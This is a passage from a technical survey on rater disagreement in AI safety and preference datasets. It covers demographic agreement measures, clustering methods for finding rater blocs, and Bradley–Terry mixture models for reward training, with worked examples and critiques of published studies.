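The second dataset in GRASP, D3, is much larger. In it, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale, and the analysis counts a score of 3 or more as offensive. At least three raters from each of eight regions labelled each comment. Agreement was low everywhere, with most coefficients near 0.1, but many group differences survived correction:

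| Group | IRR | XRR | GAI | GAI survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinosphere, over 50 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 | Yes |
| Gender other than man or woman | 0.209 | 0.096 | 2.17 | No |
| Western Europe, 18 to 30 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 | Yes |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 | Yes |
| All raters aged 18 to 30 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 1.07 | Yes |
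| All raters aged 30 to 50 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Sinosphere, 30 to 50 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.41 | Yes |

Arab, Latin American and Oceanian raters had GAIs between 1.14 and 1.18, which were significant only before correction. Raters from the Indian cultural sphere and from the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) had GAIs close to 1.

A GAI of 1.07 remains significant after correction in D3, although 1.20 did not in DICES-350, because D3 has a larger pool of annotators. Shuffled groups of well over a thousand people have nearly the same GAI every time, so even a slight departure is detectable. Statistical significance in D3 is therefore weak evidence that a difference is large enough to matter.

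The highest GAI, 2.23 for Sinosphere raters over 50, comes mostly from a small denominator. These raters' agreement with everyone else (XRR) was unusually low, and if it had been 0.02 higher, the GAI would have dropped to about 1.7. Their agreement with one another, the numerator, wasn't significantly different from that of a random group. It is also uncertain, because few comments can have had two such raters.

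The figure of 2.17 for raters of other genders is even weaker evidence, since it comes from 41 people spread across the eight regions. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe it in their text as significant after correction, but their tables mark it as significant only before correction.

### Harm in AI-generated images

In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) applied the same measures to the image ratings that later appeared in *Whose View of Safety?*. The 30 demographic groups were combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each rater scored about 50 images on how harmful the image was to them and how harmful others would find it, and the analysis uses the higher score. The researchers favoured images that trained safety raters had disagreed about, so agreement was probably lower than for typical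 images.

Black raters were the only broad group whose GAI (1.12) remained significant after correction. White raters (1.06), millennials (1.05) and women (1.04) had GAIs that were significant only before correction. Some combinations of age and ethnicity had higher GAIs. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had a GAI of 1.38 and those aged 28 to 43 had 1.29, both significant after correction. Black raters aged 44 and over had a GAI of 1.06, which wasn't significant.

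The two coefficients behind these ratios show why a GAI shouldn't be reported alone. Black raters agreed with one another about as much as members of other ethnic groups did (0.257), but had the lowest agreement with raters outside their group (0.230). The youngest Black raters had similarly low agreement with raters outside their group (0.235), but much higher agreement among themselves (0.326). A rough calculation from the three age groups puts agreement between Black raters of different generations at about 0.24, barely above their agreement with raters of other ethnicities. Describing the result as a single perspective shared by Black raters would therefore be misleading.

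*Whose View of Safety?* also estimates how often such differences would change a verdict. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and looked for images that the group would usually call unsafe and the others safe. They found 24 to 28 such images for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups, or about 6% of the 450 images that concerned bias. A project that used only raters from outside the group would probably miss all of these images.

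More recent work uses the same ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports their IRR, XRR and GAI and compares each group's scores with experts' safe and unsafe verdicts. *Whose View of Safety?* (July 2025) appears to be the latest study to report GAI. The image findings from 2024 and 2025 therefore amount to one result, which still needs to be checked with other raters and images.

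### Demographic cohesion and shared perspective

A high GAI does not necessarily mean that a group shares a perspective. Prabhakaran and colleagues explain the high GAI of White men in DICES-350 by their strong preference for "safe" over "unsafe", at nearly three to one. Across all raters, the ratio was about two to one.

The explanation works well for measures that don't correct for chance agreement, such as plurality size, the average share of a group that chooses its most popular label. Plurality size was 84% for White men, against 71% for all men and 69% for all women. But nine people who each labelled a random three-quarters of the conversations "safe" would reach about 76% without reading any of them. The choice of measure reverses the result for White raters as a whole, who had the highest plurality size of the five racial groups (74%) but tied with Asian raters for the lowest IRR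 (0.145).

A general preference for "safe" can't by itself explain White men's IRR of 0.218, because alpha corrects for it. They must have agreed to some extent about which conversations to flag. But they could have ranked the conversations the same way as everyone else and differed only in how severe a conversation had to be before they flagged it. This would raise their GAI without any deeper difference in what they considered harmful.

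A group can also have a high GAI because its members are more careful. If a fifth of the raters outside a group label at random and nobody in the group does, the GAI will be 1.25, even if all the careful raters hold the same views. To check for this, a researcher can divide XRR by the square root of the product of the two sides' IRRs. The result is about 1 if the sides differ only in how much random error their labels contain. (The normalised form of XRR in *Cross-replication Reliability* is likewise meant for judging how similar two sets of labels are.)

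For men and women in DICES-350, the result is 1.01. For smaller groups, Prabhakaran and colleagues don't report the IRR of everyone outside the group, but the pool's overall agreement, about 0.175, is a reasonable substitute. Using it gives about 0.97 for both Latine women and Black women, whose high GAIs could simply reflect more consistent labelling, and about 0.89 for White men. With nine raters, the figure for White men is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that their labels differed from other people's, even if only in strictness.

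The way DICES-350 combines answers could also make a shared perspective look stronger than it is. If one rater flags a conversation for misinformation and another flags it for bias, their overall labels will still agree.

In the image study, Rastogi and colleagues looked for shared reasoning by using a language model to summarise written comments from Black, East Asian and White women, three groups whose GAIs were significant before correction. All three raised similar concerns, including sexual content, stereotypes and violence. White women mentioned a wider range of stereotypes and referred more often to how other people might react, but the summaries showed nothing distinctive in the reasoning of Black or East Asian women. This is weak evidence against a shared perspective, since raters commented on only 8.4% of their ratings. Differences in how raters used the scale may be a simpler explanation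 for part of Black raters' distinctiveness. They gave images an average personal harm score of 1.20 out of 4, compared with 0.77 for White raters.

Averages for a group can also hide large differences between its members. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) measured how closely each rater's labels in DICES-350 correlated with GPT-4's safety ratings. These correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all raters. Within single race-gender groups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.075 among Latina women to 0.132 among Asian men. It should have been much smaller within groups than across all raters if race and gender largely determined how people judged safety. Movva and colleagues also found no group whose average ratings followed GPT-4's significantly more or less closely than a random group's would, though their test could have missed moderate differences.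 These findings make race and gender look like poor guides to how any particular rater will label. They don't contradict the GAI results, because two raters can follow GPT-4 equally closely while disagreeing with each other.

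## Finding rater blocs from the labels alone

Raters can differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how they read an instruction. Those who read it the same way may differ in age, gender and region, so comparing demographic groups would miss what they have in common. Researchers can instead start from the labels and search for raters who agree. Kairam and Heer (2016) called this "crowd-parting" in *Parting Crowds*. They clustered crowdworkers who had annotated entities in Wikipedia articles and tweets, and found subgroups that interpreted the task in different but valid ways. No single cluster contained the experts' labels, so grading the workers against the experts would have counted valid interpretations as mistakes.

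Most of the difficulty lies in telling real blocs from the accidental ones that even random labels contain.

### Average-linkage clustering

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate kappa for each pair of raters on the items that both labelled.
2. Convert it to a distance, 1 − κ. Perfect agreement gives 0, chance agreement gives 1, and anything worse than chance gives more than 1.
3. Cluster the raters by these distances.
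4. Choose the number of clusters.
5. Test whether the clusters are sharper than they would be without any blocs.

Average linkage is a common choice for the third step. It starts with each rater in a separate cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of raters with one from each cluster.

In the invented table, the pairs A and B, A and C, D and E, and D and F each have a kappa of 0.67, which makes the distance within each pair 0.33. If the program joins A and B first, C joins them at 0.50, the average of its distances from A (0.33) and B (0.67). F joins D and E in the same way. Of the nine distances between the two trios, four are 1 and five are 1.33, so their average is 1.19.

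| Step | Clusters joined | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B | 0.33 |
| 2 | D with E | 0.33 |
| 3 | C with A and B | 0.50 |
| 4 | F with D and E | 0.50 |
| 5 | A, B and C with D, E and F | 1.19 |

Breaking the ties differently changes the order of the merges but not their heights. Single linkage, which uses the closest pair instead of the average, completes each bloc at 0.33 and joins the two at 1.00. Complete linkage, which uses the farthest pair, does so at 0.67 and 1.33. The choice of linkage matters more in a large pool, where one rater who half agrees with two blocs can cause single linkage to merge them.

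### Choosing the number of clusters

The jump from 0.50 to 1.19 is a good reason to stop at two clusters. A more formal guide is the silhouette, which compares a rater's average distance to their own cluster, a, with their average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For A, a is 0.33 and b is 1.22, so s is 0.73. The average across all six raters is 0.63 with two clusters, about 0.4 with three and 0.17 with four. (A rater alone in a cluster scores 0 by convention.)

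The silhouette score is defined only for two or more clusters, so it cannot show that the raters form a single group. A researcher who chooses the number of clusters with the highest score has assumed that blocs exist and needs to test that assumption separately.

### Testing the blocs

Twelve transcripts are very few for finding rater blocs. If two raters each flag six of the twelve at random, their kappa averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.30, and it reaches 0.67 or more 4% of the time. Six random raters form 15 pairs, so on average 0.6 pairs would reach that level. The invented table has four such pairs, but any one of them could easily be due to chance.

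The whole pattern is much less likely to arise by chance. A, B and C have an average kappa of 0.56 among themselves, and so do D, E and F. Three random raters average at least 0.56 about 0.45% of the time, so both halves of a particular split would do so about 0.002% of the time. Six raters can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, so the chance that at least one split meets this standard is at most about 0.02%.

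This test's null model is that raters are independent, which is easy to reject because people who read the transcripts will usually agree more than random raters, whether or not they form blocs. A better null model assumes that all the raters are in effect trying to report the same answer key, but with unequal competence. Competence, c, is the probability that a rater knows an item's answer and doesn't have to guess.

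Suppose that half the answers are "unsafe" and that raters guess by coin toss. Two raters match for certain when both know the answer, which happens with probability c₁c₂, and otherwise they match half the time. The expected kappa is then simply

κ = c₁c₂

When all raters share one answer key, a weaker group always agrees less among itself than with a stronger group. Three raters with a competence of 0.8, for example, would have kappas of about 0.64 with one another. Three with a competence of 0.2 would have kappas of about 0.16 with the strong raters and only 0.04 among themselves. A program set to find two clusters will still return two, but the weak raters are not a real second bloc, because the members of a real one agree more with one another than with the first group.

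D, E and F have an average kappa of 0.56 among themselves and −0.19 with A, B and C. If A, B and C knew the only key and D, E and F were guessing, D, E and F would agree this well only 0.45% of the time. It's also unlikely that D, E and F used the same key but read the scale upside down, because the kappas between the trios would then be around −0.56.

With real data, a researcher can fit the one-key model and simulate many label tables from it, with the same cells left empty. Clustering each simulated table shows how often one key produces a split as sharp as the real one. Even a clear rejection of the one-key model doesn't prove there are two keys, because the model may be wrong in another way, such as treating all items as equally hard.

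Blocs should also survive small changes to the data. Removing any one transcript from the invented table leaves both blocs intact, but removing the three about medicine doses doesn't. The kappa for A and D then rises to 0.40, and the kappa for B and C falls to 0. Four pairs tie for closest, and only one of the four ways of breaking the ties produces the original blocs.

In a larger table, a researcher can bootstrap the items, cluster the raters again each time and count how often each pair ends up together. Resampling the raters as well shows whether a bloc depends on a few prolific people. Stability is necessary, but it is little help in identifying the kind of cluster, because a split between careful and careless raters could also recur in every resample.

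### k-medoids, spectral clustering and k-means

k-medoids also works directly from distances. It picks a fixed number of raters as centres and assigns everyone else to the nearest, choosing the centres that make the total distance smallest. For two clusters in the invented table, the centres are A and D, and each of the other four raters is 0.33 from one of them. Having a real person at the centre of each cluster is useful, because a researcher can read that person's labels or ask about them.

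Spectral clustering treats the raters as a network, with stronger links between raters who agree more. It looks for a division that cuts as little total link strength as possible, using the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network. Link strengths usually can't be negative, so the researcher has to adjust any negative kappas. Setting them to zero splits the invented network into two pieces with no links between them. It also erases the difference between D, who agrees with A at chance level, and E, who agrees with A less than chance.

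k-means is probably the best-known clustering method, but it doesn't properly take a distance matrix. It assigns each rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its raters' coordinates, and repeats. A matrix of 1 − κ contains no coordinates, so there is no mean of A and B to calculate. Software will usually run anyway, because it reads each row as a list of coordinates. A becomes the point (0, 0.33, 0.33, 1, 1.33, 1.33), which is the list of A's distances to all six raters.

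Running k-means on the rows of the distance matrix groups raters who have similar distances to everybody, whether or not they agree with each other. Suppose that 20 raters in a large pool form a bloc and are 0.4 apart, while a few others guess and are about 1 from everyone, including one another. The rows of two guessers differ in only two cells and are 1.4 apart, while each is about 3 from the row of any bloc member. k-means would therefore tend to put the guessers together.

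If every rater labeled every item, k-means can use the labels directly, coded as 0 and 1. The squared distance between two raters is then the number of items on which they differ, which in the invented table equals six times 1 − κ. If some labels are missing, the researcher first needs to get coordinates another way, such as multidimensional scaling, which places raters on a map whose distances approximate the matrix.

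### Latent classes and worker communities

Latent-class models group raters without pairwise distances. They assume each rater belongs to an unobserved class, and each class has its own probability of flagging each item. The program alternates between estimating these probabilities and estimating which class each rater probably belongs to. It ignores empty cells, and it gives each rater a probability of belonging to each class instead of a firm assignment. However, it has to estimate many values from limited data. Fitting two classes to the invented table means estimating 24 flagging probabilities and one class size from 72 labels.

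Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, used a simpler model for a different purpose, to recover correct labels from crowdworkers who had each supplied only a few. Their model gives every item one true label and every worker a confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each answer given each true label. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had estimated such matrices for individuals in 1979. Venanzi and colleagues added communities and treated each worker's matrix as a variation on their community's matrix. Labels from similar workers can then help estimate the matrix of a worker who supplied few.

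They chose the number of communities by marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. The averaging penalises extra communities that barely improve the fit. Unlike the silhouette, marginal likelihood can also favour a single community.

The four datasets contained almost 1.4 million labels from 3,948 workers. Many of the communities differed mainly in how they used the scale. When workers compared two pages of search results, 47% mostly picked one side or the other, 34% almost always gave no preference, and only 19% were accurate or mostly accurate. In a dataset of tweets about the weather, 91% of workers belonged to one well-calibrated community.

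Grouping raters into communities helped most when labels were scarce. The model's largest lead in accuracy over the next-best method ranged from 2.7% to 8.4% across the four datasets. With all the labels on the test items, the model did better than the same approach without communities on two datasets and worse on the other two.

A community of this kind is not necessarily a rater bloc. Suppose that transcripts 1 to 9 in the invented table are truly unsafe and the other three are safe. A and D each flag six of the nine unsafe transcripts and none of the safe ones. B, C, E and F each flag five unsafe transcripts and one safe one. Grouping the raters by confusion matrix puts A and D in one group and the other four in another, which splits both blocs. The matrix depends only on the true label, so it cannot represent a rater who flags insults but not doses.

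Nguyen, Lease and Wallace (2019) also estimated labels and clusters together, using entity labels from Mechanical Turk workers. This gave better clusters than settling the labels before clustering the workers. A joint model can still revise an early mistake about the correct labels during clustering.

### Raters with few or no shared items

Most label tables are too sparse for a reliable matrix of kappas. For two independent raters who each flag half of n shared items, the standard deviation of kappa is 1/√(n − 1). That is about 0.45 for six shared items and 0.10 for a hundred. The most extreme distances in a sparse matrix therefore tend to come from the pairs with the fewest shared items, and a clustering program weights them the same as the rest.

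A researcher can require a minimum overlap, which loses some raters, or shrink uncertain kappas towards the average or zero. Multiplying each kappa by n/(n + 20), where n is the number of items both raters labelled, shrinks it towards zero. A kappa of 0.67 becomes 0.25 if it comes from 12 items and 0.61 if it comes from 200. The 20 is arbitrary, so it's worth checking that other values give similar clusters.

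Pairs with no shared items have no kappa. Assigning them a distance of 1 treats a lack of evidence as evidence of chance agreement. If A and B had never seen the same transcript, B would then join the bloc at a distance of 0.83 instead of 0.50. In a large project, this could create clusters of people who happened to work through the same queue.

Another approach compares each rater with a model instead of with other raters. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) did this for hate-speech labels. For each text, they calculated the distance from the model's probabilities to the rater's label and to the majority label, then took the difference between the two distances. They sorted these differences into 40 bins between −1 and 1, which gave each rater a profile of 40 numbers, and used k-means to group the raters into four clusters. K-means is appropriate because the profiles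 are real coordinates.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reduces the profile to three numbers, the quartiles of scores that measure how badly a rater's labels fit a model's predictions, so raters from entirely different datasets can be compared. But raters with similar profiles don't necessarily agree. One might depart from the model by flagging insults and another by flagging doses, and their profiles could be the same even though they disagree on all of those items.

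### Agreement-based clustering in 18 languages

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried agreement-based clustering on 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech classification datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. They trained one model for each cluster of raters. Training a separate model for each rater, as some researchers do, takes a lot of computation and works badly for raters who labelled little.

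They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. For emotion datasets, where a text can have several labels, they used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both raters gave divided by the number either gave. They converted the results to distances and clustered the raters with k-means "using D as the distance matrix". Presumably the software treated each row as coordinates, which would cause the problem described above.

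The number of clusters was the smallest number of labels on any item, preferably an odd number so that the clusters could vote without ties. It was five for Hausa emotion and three everywhere else. This rule depends on how many labels a project paid for, not on how many blocs exist. If each transcript in the invented table had three labels, the rule would produce three clusters and split one of the two blocs.

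The rule also does not guarantee that every cluster has labels for every item. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, one of the three clusters had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts.

In 25 of the datasets, the number of raters equalled the number of labels per item, so Belay and colleagues treated each rater as a cluster. Only 15 datasets test the clustering. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the simplest design, in which separate models vote on each text. Macro-F1 scores each category on both missed and false labels, then averages those scores so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

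| Dataset | Raters | Trained on majority labels | One model per rater | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Moroccan Arabic | 9 | 50.3 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Sentiment, Nigerian Pidgin | 11 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 51.4 |
| Sentiment, Mozambican Portuguese | 6 | 26.5 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| Sentiment, Yoruba | 4 | 51.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 |
| Emotion, English | 82 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Emotion, Hausa | 7 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
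| Emotion, Oromo | 6 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 46.8 |
| Emotion, Somali | 6 | 47.7 | 24.1 | 43.0 |
| Emotion, Tigrinya | 6 | 48.0 | 36.1 | 56.2 |
| Hate speech, Amharic | 11 | 71.6 | 38.6 | 73.0 |
| Hate speech, English | 18 | 47.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Hate speech, Igbo | 6 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Hate speech, Oromo | 9 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 70.3 |
| Hate speech, Somali | 7 | 50.4 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Hate speech, Tigrinya | 8 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 64.0 |

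Clusters beat individual raters on 11 of the 15 datasets and beat majority labels on 11, though not the same 11. Belay and colleagues also tried two designs that train a single network with a separate output for each rater or cluster. In both, clusters again beat individual raters on 11 datasets.

The three largest gains over majority labels come from datasets where the majority-label model had apparently learned little beyond the most common label. In Nigerian Pidgin, 55% of the texts are negative, and a model that called every text negative would score about 23.7. The model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. Always predicting the most common label would score 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese and 47.5 on English hate speech, almost exactly the majority-label scores in the table. On the other 12 datasets, clusters beat majority labels on eight and do worse on four.

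The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The score for clusters on Tigrinya hate speech is 64.0 in one table and 73.7 in another. Clusters do worse than individual raters if the first figure is correct, and better if the second is.

A more basic limitation is that Belay and colleagues scored every design against majority labels. Each cluster's prediction is counted as a vote on the text's label, and the winning label is correct if it matches what most of the original raters chose. A cluster that captured a minority's view perfectly would usually be outvoted, and would lower the score whenever its prediction won. The results therefore show that clustering can help a model predict the majority label, which is useful, but they can't support the claim that clustering preserves individual perspectives.

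Even that benefit may not come from grouping raters who agree. One Pidgin rater supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, far too few to train a good model. Pooling raters' labels gives most models more data, and random groups would do the same. Belay and colleagues don't compare their clusters with random groups of the same size, which would be the simplest way to test whether it matters who is grouped with whom.

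### Clustering labels instead of raters

Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, looked more directly for minority perspectives. They trained models without demographic information to predict how each rater would label each text. They then took the model's internal representation of each text-rater pair, usually compressed it to two dimensions, and clustered the results. One person's labels can therefore fall into several clusters, which the researchers call "voices".

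In one dataset, 784 people judged whether news sentences were biased, and in the other, 398 people gave their views on statements about global warming. In the most successful setup for news bias, 7 of the 19 clusters had a political make-up that differed by more than 10% from the dataset as a whole. One cluster was 51% right-leaning, compared with 27% overall. In the global warming data, one cluster was 66% Republican, compared with 21% overall, and had an unusually large share of highly educated people.

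These differences are suggestive, but some would appear by chance. If 50 people were drawn at random from a population that is 44% left-leaning, their left-leaning share would differ from 44% by more than 10 percentage points about 15% of the time. Vitsakis and colleagues don't report how often random clusters would count as distinctive.

The number of voices is also doubtful. They chose it by silhouette score from 2 to 19, and half of the reported k-means results gave 19, the highest number allowed, which suggests that the limit determined the answer in those cases. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and sets its own number of clusters, found between 3 and 862 clusters in the news-bias data, depending on the model.

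Compression may also have created much of the apparent separation. For the best news-bias setup, the silhouette was 0.53 in two dimensions but only 0.01 without compression. At least one cluster also contained opposite labels for the same sentence, about transgender women in sport, so that cluster doesn't reflect agreement about which sentences are biased.

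## Blocs in preference comparisons used to train reward models

Clustering by kappa rarely works for preference comparisons, because most pairs of raters have no comparisons in common.

Researchers can still use a reward model to compare raters who share no items. Suppose one rater keeps choosing the shorter answer to cooking questions and another keeps choosing the shorter answer to legal questions. A reward model that favours short answers will predict both raters' choices well. To find blocs this way, researchers can use a mixture model. They assume the pool contains a few blocs, give each bloc its own rewards, and place raters in the bloc whose rewards best predict their choices.

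### Bradley–Terry mixtures

The formula that turns two reward scores into the probability of a choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In its classic form each item i has a utility uᵢ, and

P(i preferred to j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The choice probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding the same amount to every utility does not change it. Conversely, if raters choose i over j with probability p, the utility of i minus the utility of j is ln(p / (1 − p)). A reward model uses the network's scores as the utilities.

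A mixture has H sets of utilities, one for each bloc. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write it as

P(i preferred to j) = Σₕ ωₕ σ(uᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ − uⱼ⁽ʰ⁾)

where ωₕ is the share of choices that come from bloc h.

Suppose that 60% of raters choose the short answer to a prompt with probability 0.9, and 40% choose it with probability 0.2:

| | Share of raters | Probability of choosing the short answer | Reward gap |
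|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer bloc | 60% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Long-answer bloc | 40% | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Everyone pooled | 100% | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A single reward model fitted to all the choices learns a gap of 0.49, a mild preference for brevity that neither bloc has.

It also differs from the average of the two blocs' gaps, which is 0.76. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. The paper also analyses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO in effect ranks answers by Borda count, meaning by how often they win. The answer that wins most often may not have the highest average reward. If the long-answer bloc chose the short answer only 2% of the time, the short answer would still win 55% of the time overall, but the average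 gap would be −0.24, in favour of the long answer.

### Alternating between raters and rewards

The expectation–maximization algorithm (EM) fits a mixture by the same kind of alternation as a latent-class model, starting from a guess at each bloc's rewards:

1. For each rater and each bloc, multiply together the probabilities that the bloc's current rewards give to the choices the rater actually made.
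2. Use these products to assign raters to blocs.
3. Refit each bloc's rewards to the choices of its raters.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

The second step can be hard or soft. A hard assignment puts each rater entirely in the bloc with the largest product. A soft assignment gives rater i a weight for each bloc k:

γᵢₖ = ωₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(choice j) / Σₗ ωₗ ∏ⱼ Pₗ(choice j)

Each rater's weights add up to 1, and the refitting step counts the rater's choices in proportion to them. A bloc's new share, ωₖ, is the average of its weights across raters.

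In a simple example, two raters each choose between a short and a long answer ten times. The first picks the short answer nine times and the second picks it twice. The starting guess is two equal blocs that choose the short answer with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. The first rater then gets a weight of 0.99 for the 0.7 bloc, and the second gets the same weight for the 0.4 bloc. Refitting with these weights moves the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.21, so one round brings them close to the raters' observed rates of 0.9 and 0.2.

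Hard assignment can create blocs where none exist when raters make few choices. Suppose every rater has a 62% chance of picking the short answer and makes three choices. Assigning raters by their majority pick puts 68% of them in a bloc that chose the short answer 78% of the time, and 32% in a bloc that chose it 28% of the time. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The result looks rather like the real mixture above, but these raters differ only by chance. On new comparisons both blocs would choose the short answer 62% of the time, so it is worth holding back some of each rater's choices to test the blocs.

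### One population or two

If each rater answers only once, a single population that chooses the short answer with probability 0.62 produces the same distribution of answers as the two blocs, however many raters there are. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Here the pooled rate is identifiable, but the split into blocs isn't.

A second answer from each rater can distinguish two blocs from a single population. If the answers are independent, a member of the short-answer bloc repeats their choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a member of the long-answer bloc with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Self-agreement across the whole pool is therefore 0.76. In the single population, self-agreement is only 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53. Two different raters agree at that same rate of 0.53 in both cases.

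*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves the general version. It codes the two choices as +1 and −1 and measures persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between raters' average answers. Two different raters disagree more often than one rater contradicts themselves, by exactly τ/2. In the example, these rates are 47.1% and 23.6%, so τ is 0.47. The proof requires independent answers. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make a single population look like a mixture.

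Even then, two answers per rater are enough to measure how much raters differ, but not to determine whether they form blocs or how large the blocs are. Two equal blocs with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.28 would have the same pooled rate of 0.62 and the same self-agreement of 0.76 as the 60–40 split. A smooth spread of opinion with no blocs could also match both figures. A third answer could in principle distinguish the equal blocs from the 60–40 split, but detecting the difference would take thousands of raters, because 45.7% would pick the short answer all three times with equal blocs and 44.1% with the 60–40 split.

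Comparing more than two answers also helps, even if nobody records who made each choice. Suppose the example also has a medium answer, and each bloc has the same reward gap between short and medium as between medium and long. Raters then choose short over medium 62% of the time, and medium over long equally often. A single Bradley–Terry population would choose short over long 73% of the time, because its reward gaps add up. The two blocs together would do so only 62% of the time, because each is already nearly unanimous when comparing medium with short or long. But a single population might also choose short over long less than 73% of the time if its choices didn't fit Bradley–Terry well, for example because people care less about length once an answer is long enough.

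Fang and colleagues report a 2019 proof that Bradley–Terry mixtures are not always identifiable, and a 2022 proof that two-component mixtures nearly always are if there are at least five items and the data cover every pair. "Nearly always" here means that randomly chosen utilities have zero probability of being an exception. Much less is known about three or more blocs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that differing preferences can leave the best policy for a chatbot unidentifiable even when researchers know the correct choice model.

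*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds its argument on the fact that, in pairwise comparisons, two equal blocs with exactly opposite preferences look the same as a pool with no preferences. It proposes having each rater choose the best of three answers instead. Suppose half the pool strongly prefers longer answers and half strongly prefers shorter ones, with a gap of 2 in reward between neighbouring lengths. Only 12% would choose the medium answer, compared with a third of raters who had no preference.

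Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general theorem that the whole distribution of preferences can be identified from one choice per rater, given at least three options and unlimited raters. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that those features vary widely, and that raters' preferences are unrelated to the answers they see. The last condition would fail if a project sent medical questions to doctors. Many varied binary choices from each rater would also identify the distribution, but the number required grows with the number of features in the reward model.

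### Unreliable raters in a mixture

A model can also explain disagreement without blocs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. It describes a model in which all raters share one set of rewards, but each has a reliability, β, that multiplies the reward gap between two answers. With a gap of 2.20 in favor of the short answer, a rater with a β of 1 picks it 90% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 picks it 75% of the time, and one with a β of 0 picks it 50% of the time.

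No positive β produces a rate of 0.2. Carelessness can move a rater's choices towards 50% but not past it, so the long-answer bloc in the example must differ from the other bloc in some way besides carelessness. A bloc that chose the short answer 55% of the time would be much weaker evidence of such a difference.

That further difference could still be an error. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) notes that one model of worker reliability amounts to a mixture of a set of rewards and the same rewards with their signs reversed. The model therefore can't distinguish people who want the opposite of what everyone else wants from people who misread which button means "better".

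### Forced choices between acceptable answers

Some raters who seem to prefer an answer may have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues account for this by assuming that raters who would call a tie, or would rather not answer, pick either answer with equal probability when the interface makes them choose. Under this assumption, if the pooled rate of choosing the short answer is 62%, up to 76% of raters could be such raters. At that maximum, the remaining 24% all choose the short answer, and half of the 76% choose it by chance, adding 38 percentage points.

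Researchers can measure this share by letting raters abstain, but not by collecting repeated answers. In the paper's simulations, a program had to choose whether to average over a disagreement, personalise for it, or ask raters for more information. With 512 anonymous binary choices per question, it did little better than chance. It chose reliably only after the researchers added both repeated answers and answers with an option to abstain, at most 64 of each per question. The simulated raters behaved exactly as the proofs assume, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how common hidden ties are.

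Hidden Consensus, the Malaysian study, offers some evidence from real people, because its participants could accept as many of the three answers as they liked. Some prompts have more than one good answer. For example, the date of Malaysia's independence is 1957 if the question refers to the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it refers to the wider Malaysia. Forcing raters to choose one date would split people who might all have accepted both.

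Chua and colleagues also show how picking one winner per prompt distorts the totals. Answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. But a majority of judges accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, so the three were almost equally popular. Most of A's lead probably comes from tie-breaking, because ties are common with only three judges per prompt and software often breaks them by picking the answer listed first. If judges had accepted all three answers independently at the same overall rate, that rule alone would have given A about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19.

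### Training for more than one bloc

A project with separate rewards for each bloc can train one chatbot for everybody. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate the blocs' rewards with hard assignment, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of whichever bloc is worst off at each step.

Their experiments also show what a single reward model does to a minority. They used GPT-4 to play raters with two conflicting sets of preferences, and varied how many raters came from each group:

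| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
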